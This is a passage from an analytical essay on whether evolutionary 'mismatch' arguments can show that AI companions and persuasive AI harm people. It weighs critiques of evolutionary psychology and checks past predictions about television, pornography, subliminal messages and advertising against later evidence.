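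Each person tried both diets in random order, so these trials are good evidence that something about the food makes people eat more. They are much weaker evidence about which evolved trait is involved, or whether one is. Hall's participants ate faster on the ultra-processed diet, and its solid food had more calories per gram. Their extra calories came from fat and carbohydrate while their protein intake hardly changed, as one would expect if people eat until they have had enough protein. They also rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which is some evidence against the idea that ultra-processed food is a supernormal stimulus. The results would also look the same if people had learned their eating habits in childhood. A hospital could use these trials to justify changing its menus without accepting any evolutionary explanation.

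### The same tests for AI companions

When people claim that AI companions cause harm by exploiting an evolved need to bond, the "need to bond" could mean an infant's attachment to a carer, romantic love, friendship, or the urge to look after something helpless. These probably evolved at different times and respond to different cues, so the claim needs separate evidence for each.

The evolutionary case is strongest for infant attachment. A human baby dies without a carer, so selection almost certainly shaped how babies seek one out and hold on. The psychiatrist John Bowlby coined the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the ancestral environment in his 1969 book on attachment. Lloyd and colleagues cite children in Romanian orphanages, whom paid staff raised collectively on a strict routine. These children had lower IQs, less brain activity, and poorer language and attachment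 than other children. This supports the view that young children need close, stable care. It is little evidence about how a chatbot affects an adult who had such care and may have plenty of other people in their life.

To apply infant attachment to adult users, researchers would have to show that the users' feelings for a chatbot draw on the same system. If so, users should turn to the chatbot when they are frightened or ill, calm down when they talk to it, and become distressed when the developer shuts it down. If they mostly open it when they are bored, the cause is some other trait or just habit.

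The population is easier to name, since nearly all humans form bonds. But suppose the harm is rare, and only one user in fifty becomes seriously isolated. A trait that all fifty share cannot explain why that one did. Most of the explanation would have to come from something that differs between users, such as loneliness, illness or the design of the app.

Genetic evidence like that for *APOL1* will probably never be available for the need to bond. Lea and colleagues point out that a gene can contribute to a mismatch even when everyone has the same version of it, but researchers then can't identify it because they have nobody with a different version to compare. The more universal the need to bond is, the more this problem applies. Counting the lack of genetic evidence against the claim would be unfair, but nobody should write as if such evidence existed.

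The first of the three tests is easier to apply to AI companions than to food. Almost everyone alive in 2015 lived without AI companions, and surveys recorded how lonely many of them were, so researchers don't need to visit hunter-gatherers to find a comparison group. Simply comparing today's users with non-users would mislead, however, because lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion.

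A bigger difficulty is that 2015 was not E1. Many people already lived alone, far from their families, and kept in touch by phone. A comparison with 2015 can show what AI companions added, but not whether people were well matched to their social lives before. If isolation drives people to AI companions, the mismatch may be between people and isolation, and the companion could be a symptom or even a partial remedy.

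For the second test, researchers can randomly assign people to use a companion or not, and they have begun to do so. Such a trial can show whether companions cause harm, but not whether bonding is the reason. To test that, researchers could change one cue, as the white lines did on the solar panels. They could give people versions of the same companion that differ only in one feature, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations, says it cares, speaks in a human voice or sends the first message. They should also give some people an equally absorbing app that doesn't act like a person. If a puzzle game that takes up as many hours leaves its players just as isolated, the harm comes from the lost time rather than from the need to bond.

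Quick, attentive replies are one candidate for the cue. In E1, someone who listened closely was giving up time they could have spent on something else, and would probably help in other ways too. A chatbot can listen to millions of people at once but can't give any of them that kind of practical help. Attentiveness would then be the counterpart of polarised light, a sign that no longer reliably indicates what it used to. This idea needs testing, because nobody has measured attentiveness and its effects on users with nearly the precision of the work on insects.

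The third test requires evidence that the bond leads to the harm. A strong bond is not enough, since it might comfort people without changing the rest of their lives. Researchers would have to find, for example, that the cues that strengthen the bond also lead people to see their friends less and become lonelier as a result.

Even if all of this succeeds, the need could be either evolved or learned. It would help to know whether people who grew up in very different societies respond to the same cues in the same way. Lea and colleagues recommend working with subsistence societies that are changing quickly, and psychologists could study how people there react to their first AI companion. But phones, wages and town life tend to arrive together, so it would be hard to tell their effects apart.

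Some of the evidence cannot be collected. Nobody can observe what friendship or romantic love did for survival over the long period in which they evolved, whereas biologists can still put a mayfly beside a pond. Present-day foragers offer hints, but they have histories of their own, and many of them trade with or work for their neighbours. No population, past or present, can show how people in E1 would have treated a talking machine. If harm means fewer surviving children, even the effects in E2 will take decades to measure. Over the next few years, trials could at most establish that AI companions harm some users through the bonds those users form with them. The mismatch claim would then have roughly as much support as the one about ultra-processed food has now.

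## How evolutionary explanations go wrong

Critics have objected to evolutionary explanations of behaviour for almost fifty years, and most of their objections also apply to mismatch claims about AI. Evolutionary psychologists, who try to explain mental traits by the problems those traits evolved to solve, have some good replies, but several of their replies defend only part of the mismatch argument.

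### Stories and by-products

Resting a dome on rounded arches necessarily creates spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces between two arches that meet at a right angle. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill the spandrels so neatly that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin (1979) used this example in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* to argue that biologists were too quick to see adaptations. They complained that their colleagues divided organisms into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each, when some traits are only by-products of others.

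They also objected that no evidence seemed able to disprove such stories. If one failed, a biologist could think up another without considering that the trait might have no function. Gould explained in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he was not denying natural selection, only that it is responsible for everything in the form of organisms.

Lim and colleagues suggest that the habit of treating chatbots as people is an adaptation, because an early human who imagined that a tiger was planning an attack would have kept away from it and been safer. But the habit might instead be a by-product of understanding speech, since listeners have to guess what a speaker means and wants. People should see intentions most readily in things that could hurt them if the habit evolved as a defence, and in things that talk if it comes from language.

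A by-product can still cause a mismatch, so mistaking it for an adaptation matters mainly for prediction. Researchers can use a trait's function to make a good guess at which new conditions will disrupt it, but if they have the function wrong, they will look for the wrong conditions.

The best reply to the charge that evolutionary explanations are just stories is that researchers have tested some of these hypotheses and given them up. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) describes three. According to the best known, women seek a committed partner for his resources but may seek good genes from other men, and so should prefer masculine men more strongly around ovulation. Studies from 1998 onward seemed to support this, and a meta-analysis of 50 studies found small shifts of this kind. Another meta-analysis, of 58 studies,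 found none. A study that followed 584 women found no link between ovulation and a preference for masculine faces. In another study, which used urine tests to date ovulation, 157 women found men in general more attractive on fertile days but showed no extra preference for masculine men. Some of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis now accept that the early claims were probably too bold.

The second hypothesis was that men evolved to be more willing to rape when they cannot attract partners. Surveys found instead that men with more consensual partners were more likely to report having used force. The third was that gay men pass on their genes by helping relatives raise children. A man shares half as many genes with a niece as with a daughter, so his help would have to add two extra nieces or nephews to the family for each child he did not have. Nobody has found help on that scale. In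 several industrialised countries, gay men do not report investing more in their relatives' children than other men do, although some studies in Samoa and Mexico found that males attracted to men were more generous uncles.

Evolutionary hypotheses can fail, but it is less clear how often researchers accept that one has failed, because Costello and colleagues chose these three from among the most convincingly refuted. They also defend revising a hypothesis when a prediction fails while keeping the broader theory, which is reasonable only if the revised hypothesis makes a new prediction that could also fail. The ovulation hypothesis had about twenty years of apparent support before the large studies contradicted it, and research on AI companions is much younger than that.

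Costello and colleagues concede that vague hypotheses are all too easy to popularise. They suggest spotting them by asking whether the hypothesis could still be true if its prediction turned out to be false. If it could, the prediction was not a real test. The forum post that expects "something somewhere" in the brain to be exploitable does badly by this standard, because however many techniques fail, the weakness could still be somewhere else.

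### One savannah for every trait

Lim and colleagues describe human psychology as well adapted to life in small, egalitarian, kin-based nomadic tribes on the African savannah. They treat every trait as adapted to the same ancestral environment, but early humans lived in many places and inherited much of their psychology from earlier species.

Other evolutionary psychologists are more careful. In *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating*, Goetz, Pillsworth and colleagues (2019) refer to a likely range of ancestral conditions and pick out the features that matter to the trait they study. For mate choice, these include small groups and limited travel, which meant a person might meet only a few dozen potential mates in a lifetime. A dating app can show someone hundreds within days, which is a change whatever the ancestral landscape looked like.

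The same reply works for the bare claim that AI is new, since nobody in any ancestral environment met a talking machine. It works less well for claims about what people did encounter there. In *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, Cofnas (2016) describes one such claim, by the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, about the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half of people cooperate even when they play once with an anonymous stranger. Kanazawa argues that they do so because anonymous, one-off dealings did not exist in E1, so people behave as if they will meet the other player again.

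Lim and colleagues, on the other hand, need an E1 in which outsiders were common and dangerous enough for selection to make people wary of them. Both descriptions could be right if the same neighbouring bands met repeatedly, sometimes violently. But then the argument depends on how often people met strangers and how those meetings went, and calling E1 "the savannah" doesn't specify either.

### The matching problem

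The philosopher Subrena Smith raised a more basic difficulty in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019). To explain a present-day mental mechanism by ancestral selection, a researcher has to match it to a mechanism in ancestral minds that people today inherited and that selection favoured for the job the explanation gives it. A similar function is not enough to establish the match. Freethought Blogs' *When will the criticisms of evolutionary psychology sink in?* (2020) explains that modern minds might resemble early human ones without selection having produced the resemblance or genes having transmitted it. For instance, people in both periods could have learned the same thing from similar experiences.

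Smith, writing for ProSocial World (2020), concludes that the problem cannot be solved and that true evolutionary explanations of present human behaviour are therefore impossible. Maung, in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (2024), extends the objection to mental disorders, including those that psychiatrists explain as mismatches. Mismatch explanations also depend on matching a present mechanism to an ancestral one, because they attribute the disorder to a mechanism that selection supposedly shaped.

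ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible*, a reply to Smith, makes the fair point that being untestable does not make a hypothesis false. Even if Smith is right that the evidence cannot be obtained, it does not follow that the mind is a general-purpose learner.

Costello and colleagues answer that cosmologists and geologists also study a past they cannot visit, by working out what traces it should have left. Their example is disgust. If it evolved to protect people from disease, it should respond more to signs of infection than to harmless things, in every culture. If researchers had found otherwise, the hypothesis would have failed.

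This shows that the hypothesis can be refuted, but Smith's complaint is mainly about confirmation. An experiment on living people can show that disgust tracks infection, but Costello and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot by itself show that selection is the reason. They therefore also look at whether a trait appears in all societies, whether it develops at the age when it would be useful, and whether related species share it. Together, such evidence can make a match probable, so Smith's "impossible" seems too strong for traits that have it.

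Claims about AI vary in how well they meet this standard. An infant's bond with its carer meets it fairly well, since other primates have something similar and it appears early in life. Trust in a fluent written answer meets it poorly, because writing is only a few thousand years old. The claim has to be about how people judged speakers, and it needs further evidence that readers use the same mechanism.

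Trust in fluent text is a weakness whatever its origin, so it can still count in an estimate of risk even if no match has been found. But in that case the evolutionary explanation adds nothing unless it also gives a reason to think the trust will be hard to unlearn.

### Learning, recent selection and niche construction

People who make mismatch arguments tend to treat humans as fixed while the world changes around them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Cofnas quotes, answers that "novelty is not new" for humans. Their environment changed repeatedly as they evolved, and some researchers think general intelligence is an adaptation for coping with such change. Critics call this idea contradictory because selection can prepare a species only for conditions that recur. Cofnas replies that the experience of disruption recurs even if the particular changes differ each time.

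Evolutionary psychologists accept that behaviour is flexible. Costello and colleagues expect the underlying mechanisms to be universal but the resulting behaviour to vary with circumstances. Lim and colleagues expect more intelligent people to handle AI better, and they cite a study in which younger adults were better than older ones at telling AI speech from human speech. These points make it harder to defend the fourth premise of the argument about AI, that people will not correct the error in time. The premise could still be true, because learning needs feedback, and a reader who never finds out that a post was machine-made cannot learn from the mistake.

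Selection also continued after farming began. It cannot have prepared anyone for AI directly, but it could affect what counts as E1. People have lived in towns, traded with strangers and listened to professional persuaders for thousands of years. If selection changed how people trust during that time, then the relevant E1 is partly urban, and AI departs less from it than from the savannah. How much selection acted on trust in that period is unknown.

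Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown raised another objection in 2006. They argued that evolutionary psychologists overestimate adaptive lag because they overlook niche construction, the process by which organisms change their own surroundings. Humans build much of the world they live in, generally to suit themselves, so we should expect many of its new features to fit human nature quite well. People can often change the features that don't.

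Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, accept that some animals benefit from what they build. Beavers build dams and termites build ventilated mounds without any obvious harm to themselves. Yong and Kanazawa suggest that these animals changed their surroundings slowly enough for their bodies and habits to evolve along with the structures, whereas people introduce new technology suddenly.

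AI differs from a beaver's dam in who lives with the results, as well as in speed. Beavers live behind the dam they build, but a company that builds a companion app does not have to live with the app's effects on a lonely user, and it may earn more the longer that user stays. Niche construction gives good reason to expect a tool to suit people who design it for themselves or can easily give it up, but less reason when one group builds the environment and another lives in it.

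### What "evolutionarily novel" means

Whether something is new depends on how one describes it. Cofnas discusses vegetarianism, which looks new because all our ancestors ate meat until recently, but also looks old because every society has rules about what people may eat. Similarly, an AI system is new when described as a machine that answers questions, but not when described as a confident adviser who flatters the listener. A writer can therefore make almost any use of AI count as novel or familiar by choosing the description.

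Cofnas proposes to settle such cases by looking at the trait's selected effect, the effect for which selection favoured it. An environment is novel for that trait only if it prevents or weakens this effect. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to nectar. If the flowers move from the north of the hive to the south, the dance changes but the bees still find nectar, so the environment is not novel in this sense. By contrast, a jackdaw reared by hand later courts humans, and its courtship no longer leads to young, so its environment is novel for courtship.

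He distinguishes four ways this can happen. The trait may fail to develop, as when the drug thalidomide damages a baby's arms in the womb. It may develop normally but have no effect, as when factory soot blackened the trees that had camouflaged pale moths. The animal may mistake one thing for another, as the jackdaw does. Or it may respond in a way that no longer achieves anything. A cat in a flat stalks shadows and pounces on string but eats from a dish, so its stalking and pouncing no longer lead to a meal.

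The jackdaw and the cat suggest two ways to think about AI companions. A user might mistake software for a friend. Or the user might know perfectly well that it is software, but get conversation from it and have to look elsewhere for other parts of friendship, such as help with moving house. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine might help in the first case but would do nothing in the second.

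This is an improvement because it depends on what a trait still does rather than on what looks new. Whether the novelty is harmful is a separate question, and Cofnas notes that new technology has removed many old sources of suffering.

His test requires knowing the selected effect, so the matching problem returns. Suppose the desire for company spread because companions defended each other and shared food. A chatbot can do neither, so it is novel for that desire. But if the desire spread because people learned useful things from each other, a chatbot may serve it rather well. Whether the chatbot counts as novel therefore depends on an unknown history, even when the user and the app are the same.

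### Two opposite predictions about AI

Lim and colleagues apply the mismatch idea to five evolved motives, including self-protection and affiliation (the drive to make and keep friends and allies). For self-protection, they predict that people will distrust AI more the more human it seems, because they will see an unfamiliar human-like being as a member of an outside group. They cite economic games in which people gave more to a human than to a machine, and a team game in which players treated opposing robots worse than opposing humans.

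They predict that AI will hijack the affiliation motive and lead people to accept and spread falsehoods that suit their group. They cite experiments in which readers found AI-written news as credible as articles from real news organisations. Whether the outlet's politics matched the reader's own affected credibility more than whether AI had written the article.

Together, the two predictions cover almost any result. If people distrust an AI, they are protecting themselves from an outsider. If they trust it, the AI has hijacked their wish to belong. If the trust does them good, it counts as a match. Either prediction could be false in an experiment without counting against the framework, so the framework fails the test that Costello and colleagues propose.

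Goetz and colleagues face a similar choice between predictions about online dating, where people have much less information about each other than they would in person. Evolved mechanisms might lead people to discount this limited information as unreliable, or to rely on it more heavily because they have nothing else. Goetz and colleagues leave the question open, which is a better use of the mismatch idea than predicting both outcomes.

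The two predictions about AI are compatible if they apply under different conditions, and the evidence that Lim and colleagues collect suggests two such conditions. The first is whether people know they are dealing with an AI. In the economic games, they knew they were dealing with a machine. In one study of social media posts, people did not know which posts were AI-generated, and they rated those as highly as posts by human influencers. The second is whether people see the AI as part of their group. People are less competitive with a robot on their own team than with a human on the other side. So the framework could predict that people distrust a human-like AI when they know what it is and nothing identifies it as a member of their group, and that the distrust fades when either condition changes.

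Some users of the companion app Replika treat it much like a romantic partner, even though they know it is a commercial product. To explain this, Lim and colleagues would have to say that an AI can become an insider over time, perhaps by remembering what the user said and taking their side. Before seeing the results, they would also have to say roughly how long this takes. Otherwise, they could use the exception to explain away any failed prediction.

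To test the combined version, researchers could then have everyone talk to the same AI, but randomly vary whether participants know it is an AI, whether it is on their team, and how human it sounds. The outsider explanation would be less plausible if people who knew it was an AI, and had no team in common with it, trusted it more when it sounded more human, or if they distrusted a plainly mechanical program just as much.

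Even if the predictions held, people might distrust AI simply because they have learned that it makes mistakes. A study that Lim and colleagues cite suggests how to tell whether people distrust AI for this reason or because they treat it as an outsider. People sitting in the dark were more likely to associate an outside group with dangerous traits, such as being criminal, but not with unflattering but harmless ones, such as being lazy. If people treat AI as an outsider, darkness should make it seem more hostile but no less accurate. People who merely doubt its accuracy have no reason to react to the lighting. Researchers would first need to replicate the original finding.

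There is some evidence against the idea that AI misleads people because it is new. If that were the reason, AI-made falsehoods should deceive people more than human-made ones. Lim and colleagues report that, on the evidence available in 2025, they did not. People may instead have a general weakness for claims that flatter their own side, which AI can exploit as human propagandists do.

### Why mismatches seem so common

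Lim's co-author Jose Yong is gloomier about technology. He and Kanazawa argue in their paper that important technologies usually begin as matches but almost never stay that way.

They give three reasons. Societies make a solution available to everyone because the least capable need it, so most people get too much of it, as with food in supermarkets. Some technologies stimulate people more than anything in nature does, which makes ordinary pleasures seem dull. Others leave evolved abilities unused. One example they give is the microwave oven, which saves the body from using calories to warm cold food.

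Much of the imbalance between matches and mismatches comes from how Yong and Kanazawa define them. A match has to solve a problem that people could not otherwise solve and create no new problem. A mismatch needs only one new problem that affects fitness, however minor. Suppose a technology has ten independent effects on people, each with a 90 percent chance of causing no new problem. The chance that all ten are harmless is about 35 percent, and with twenty effects it falls to 12 percent. Matches would be rare by this standard even if most effects of most technologies were good.

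The clearest case is medicine, which Yong and Kanazawa class as a mismatch partly because it keeps alive some people who "should have" died. They reject the objection that more people would die without medicine because they are comparing the actual present with the actual past, not with an imaginary present that lacks medicine. That comparison is coherent, but deciding whether AI is dangerous requires a different one, between a world with AI and a world without it.

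They also answer the complaint that mismatch can explain anything bad. They say a harm counts only if it results from something new in the environment. This excludes some cases, such as low moods that people have always had, but it still includes every side effect of every invention. And because they set no deadline for the harm to appear, a technology that has done no harm so far is not a counterexample.

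Selective attention probably explains part of the remaining imbalance. Yong and Kanazawa want to study technologies with a large impact, so they set aside simple tools such as mugs and nail clippers, which they agree seldom cause serious mismatches. Researchers and doctors also have reasons to focus on harm. People go to a clinic about back pain from sitting all day, but not to report that a technology works well, such as a roof that keeps the rain out. As Yong and Kanazawa observe, few papers discuss matches at all.

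Nobody knows how large this part is. To find out, researchers would have to list technologies before looking at their effects, then judge the benefits and harms of each by the same standard. Without such a list, the number of published mismatches is weak evidence about the next technology. If people can tell a mismatch story about a harmless invention almost as easily as about a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the story is if the danger is real than if it is not) is close to one, and hearing the story should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

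## Predictions about mass media and advertising, and what happened

Past predictions about mass media can help show whether mismatch arguments identify real dangers. Photographs, films and television were as foreign to any ancestral environment as AI is. People made confident predictions about what these media would do to the human mind, and some of those predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened.

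### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires knowing what its author predicted, whether the author appealed to evolved limits or only to human weakness, what result would have counted as a success, and what the best later evidence shows.

Most famous warnings about the media contain no mention of evolution. Neither a failed warning about gullible shoppers nor a successful one about cigarette advertising is therefore evidence about the mismatch argument. Warnings based on evolved limits need to be scored separately from those based on human weakness.

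A prediction must be judged by what it originally claimed. Otherwise, almost anything bad about television could count as a correct prediction for someone who once said that television was bad. An evolutionary prediction also includes an explanation of the predicted effect, and that explanation can be wrong even if the effect occurs.

The best evidence comes from large randomized studies by researchers with no stake in the answer. When random assignment would be unethical, as with exposing children to years of cigarette advertising, the next best evidence comes from studies that follow the same people over time.

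A handful of well-known predictions cannot yield a hit rate, because nobody has a list of the forecasts that people have forgotten.

### Television characters as friends

Satoshi Kanazawa, who with Yong later argued that technologies almost never stay matched to human nature, made one of the clearest evolutionary predictions about television. *Bowling with our imaginary friends* (Kanazawa, 2002) responded to Robert Putnam, who blamed television for Americans' withdrawal from clubs, churches and bowling leagues. Kanazawa reasoned that in E1, if you repeatedly saw a realistic image of someone, you and that person knew each other, so the brain should register television characters as friends.

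His supporting example was pornography. Men get erections from photographs, although photographs offer no chance to reproduce. This is a good example of an old response to a new input, and it shows that a response can persist even when a man knows he is looking at a picture. But a reflex is quite different from a belief about how many friends one has, so the example gives his claim only limited support.

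Kanazawa predicted that people who watch more television should feel as if they have more friends. American women are more likely than men to count relatives among their close friends, and men are more likely to count colleagues, so he expected the effect to come from programmes about families for women and programmes about people at work for men. Putnam's view seemed to imply that heavy viewers of any kind would be less satisfied with their friendships.

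To test this, Kanazawa used the General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of American adults. In the 1986 data, from 832 women and 606 men, people who had more friends and saw them more often were more satisfied with their friendships, as one would expect. The 1993 survey asked roughly 610 women and 430 men how often they watched various kinds of programme, on a five-step scale from never to every day. For each step up in watching dramas and sitcoms, women's satisfaction with their friendships was 0.08 points higher on a seven-point scale, so a woman who watched them every day would score about a third of a point above one who never did. Men's satisfaction showed no link with dramas and sitcoms, but it was 0.16 points higher for each step up in watching public television and 0.14 points higher for news. The result for news narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical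 significance.

Part of this apparent success is weak, because the women's result only just passed the same threshold. Kanazawa made six comparisons, three kinds of programme for each sex, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. The men's result for public television is too strong to dismiss as chance, but its meaning is less clear, because Kanazawa assumed that public television shows more people at work and did not count them.

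The sociologist Jeremy Freese objected that people who are content with one part of their lives tend to be content with the others. Once he compared satisfaction with friendships to satisfaction with life in general, the link with television disappeared. Kanazawa (2003), in *The relativity of relative satisfaction*, replied by rerunning his analysis with a different control, a question asking whether people were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The results for women's sitcoms and men's public television survived, while the one for men's news faded. A question with only three possible answers is a blunt measure of contentment, though, so it may have left some of Freese's explanation in place. (Freese has since come to think that the idea had more merit than he allowed.)

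Neither of Kanazawa's papers discusses a bigger problem in his own figures. He controlled for total hours of television watched. Among men, each extra hour a day was associated with satisfaction about 0.11 to 0.13 points lower, and this link was statistically stronger than the one for news. Among women there was no clear link. Kanazawa's first prediction was about watching more television, and on that measure the men's results seem to fit Putnam's view better than his own.

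The survey also doesn't establish the direction of influence. Women with good friends may watch sitcoms because their friends talk about the shows. The survey also measured satisfaction, which is different from feeling that one has more friends.

Psychologists later tested a milder version of the idea. University at Buffalo's *TV can foster feelings of belonging* describes four studies of the "social surrogacy hypothesis", which holds that favourite programmes can give people a sense of belonging when they lack real belonging. In the largest, 701 students reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, and feeling less lonely while they watched. This fits Kanazawa's idea that characters partly take the place of friends. However, it doesn't require viewers to confuse the two, since people can take comfort from a novel while knowing that its characters are fictional.

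A brain-imaging study described in Dolan (2023), *Loneliness blurs brain’s line between real friends and fictional characters, study finds*, comes closer to testing for confusion. It suggests that lonely people may blur the boundary between real friends and television characters. If the confusion came simply from having a brain that evolved before television, it should not depend much on loneliness.

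The prediction is therefore partly supported. People do respond socially to characters on a screen, but the evidence that they mistake them for friends is weak. Kanazawa also did not predict any harm. He thought that, to the brain, watching television was a way of taking part in a community. Putnam made the gloomy forecast in this dispute, and he did not base it on evolution.

### Centrefolds and love for a partner

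The evolutionary psychologist Douglas Kenrick made a more alarming prediction. He started from the fact that a lukewarm object feels warmer to a hand that has just been in cold water. In a 1977 study, male students who had been watching *Charlie's Angels*, a television series with glamorous leads, rated a photograph of an average-looking woman as less attractive than other students did. Kenrick then asked whether the same contrast could affect how men see their own partners.

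Slate (2016) describes an experiment that Douglas Kenrick, Sara Gutierres and Laurie Goldberg published in 1989. They told people in relationships that the study was about controversial art. Some judged abstract paintings, and others judged nude centrefolds of the opposite sex from magazines such as *Playboy* and *Playgirl*. Afterwards everyone answered questions about their partner. Men who had seen the centrefolds reported being less attracted to their partners and loving them less, while women showed no such effect.

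Kenrick's explanation was evolutionary. A man in E1 who kept seeing beautiful, available women would have had good reason to think he could find another mate. Magazines give men the same impression even though the women in them are not available. On this theory, women should be less affected because selection made them less attentive to looks.

If the claim is right, men who see centrefolds should rate their partners lower than men who see abstract art, and other laboratories should be able to reproduce the difference. Lehmiller (2016) points out in *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships* that the original result rested on only 30 men. With 15 men in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for 16 pictures.

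Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues published three replications in 2017, each with at least 120 men and 90 women. They expected to find the effect and wanted to build on it. Kenrick advised them on the materials, suggested newer centrefolds and later reviewed their paper. None of the replications found the effect in men or in women. If the groups were equal in size, each replication could reliably detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, and the three together could detect one of about 0.3 standard deviations. The large effect that made the 1989 study famous probably does not exist, though a smaller one still could.

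Kenrick told Slate that he was shocked, and offered several possible reasons. The replications ran online, where people may pay less attention or feel awkward about looking at nudes in a café. Lehmiller points out that an effect found only in a laboratory would matter little, because most people look at pornography on the internet.

Kenrick also suggested that pornography is now so common that "the damage has been done". On this view, men's love for their partners has already fallen everywhere, so a few more pictures make no difference. This explanation could excuse almost any failed prediction of harm, but it can be tested. If it is right, men who rarely see pornography should still show the effect, and men who give it up should recover. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* mentions a small experiment in which people who gave up pornography for three weeks reported more commitment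 to their partners than people who gave up a favourite food. This supports Kenrick's suggestion, but the finding now in doubt also came from a small experiment.

*Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025) describes a newer study that did find lower ratings. The psychologist Alicia McLean assigned 144 adults in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic film, an action film or a cartoon, all about pirates. Heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable. The films were well chosen, because they shared a theme and included one that was exciting without being explicit. But about two-thirds of the participants were women, so there were at most about 48 men, or 16 per film, before excluding those who were not heterosexual. McLean also measured many outcomes in several groups, and most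 showed no effect. This result is about as fragile as the one from 1989 and does not outweigh the replications.

Pornography may still harm relationships in some other way. According to Slate, the sociologist Sam Perry analyzed interviews with more than 1,000 Americans in 2006 and again in 2012. People who used more pornography in 2006 tended to report worse marriages in 2012, even when Perry compared people whose marriages were equally good at the start. One explanation is that couples who disapprove of pornography suffer from the shame and quarrels it causes. In that case, the harm would depend on a couple's values and could fade as attitudes change, and explaining it would not require a mechanism that miscounts available mates.

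The evolutionary prediction fails on the best evidence, but Lim and colleagues, writing about AI in 2025, still cite the 1989 experiment to show how attractive strangers undermine commitment. Anyone who counts supporting studies in the mismatch literature has to allow for findings like this one, which are still cited after larger studies have failed to reproduce them.

### Hidden persuaders

The best-known fears about advertising belong to the other class. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said that over six weeks popcorn sales rose by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18 percent. He claimed only that messages could reach people below the level of awareness, and did not attribute this weakness to evolution.

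If the prediction had been correct, a controlled test would have shown a similar rise. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme, and viewers did not make more calls. Vicary admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* in 1962 that he had collected too little data to mean anything.

A much weaker effect may exist. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the name of an iced tea brand on a computer screen in experiments with 61 and 105 students. The students became more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were already thirsty, and they made the choice straight afterwards.

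Vance Packard's book *The Hidden Persuaders*, also from 1957, made a broader case, describing how advertisers had hired psychologists to uncover the wishes and fears behind people's purchases. In one example, researchers working for Chrysler concluded that men saw a convertible as a sort of mistress but would end up buying a sensible saloon, so dealers put convertibles in their windows to draw men in. Packard warned that politicians were starting to use the same methods on voters.

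Packard took much of his evidence from the persuaders' own accounts of their success, and they had services to sell. His language of hidden needs and irrational urges owed more to Freud than to Darwin. He also thought that people who understood the methods could choose not to be persuaded, so he believed the weakness could be corrected.

His claim is harder to evaluate than Vicary's because he gave no figure. A fair reading is that professional advertising informed by psychology should substantially change what people buy and how they vote. Nobody has tested the campaigns he described, but economists and political scientists have since measured the effects of many others.

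### What advertisements achieve

The effect of an advertisement is hard to measure because companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing neighbouring American counties on either side of a border between television markets. Shoppers in the two counties are similar but see different amounts of advertising, for reasons that have little to do with them.

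Across 288 brands of packaged goods, the median advertising elasticity (the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent) was 0.014. Doubling the median brand's advertising would therefore raise its sales by about 1 percent. For about two-thirds of the brands, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. More than 80 percent of the brands would have made more money by advertising slightly less. Earlier estimates had been several times larger, probably in part because journals prefer to publish positive results.

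These figures are a strong reason to doubt that ordinary television advertising controls shoppers, but they don't show that advertising has no effect. Most of the brands were familiar, and people who have bought the same soup for years have little to learn from another commercial. The figures also compare more advertising with less. What people buy might change more if soup weren't advertised at all, but this method can't measure how much.

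Political advertising is no more effective. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by post, phone, advertisement or a visit. Its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day did persuade some people, but the effect had usually disappeared by the vote. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

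Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) reached a similar answer with a different method in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with about 34,000 people. Each participant watched one or two of the advertisements, or an unrelated one, and answered questions soon afterwards. On average, a political advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

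They also looked for conditions under which advertisements worked much better, such as a negative message, a battleground state or a viewer from the candidate's own party, and found little variation. This counts against a common reply, that the average is small only because campaigns have not yet matched the right message to the right voter. It does not rule the reply out, since the experiments tested the messages that campaigns had actually made, and those may all have been mediocre. (Psychologists' explanations of why people resist persuasion are a separate matter.)

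Packard's broad prediction therefore fits the evidence poorly for established brands and general elections, and better where people have no settled habit or loyalty.

### Food and cigarette marketing to the young

Health campaigners' warnings about marketing to young people, who have fewer settled habits than adults, have held up much better. These warnings also belong to the class that relies only on human weakness. Campaigners argued that children don't understand what an advertisement is for, and that teenagers care a great deal about looking grown-up. One could add an evolved taste for sweetness or concern with status, but the campaigners did not need either.

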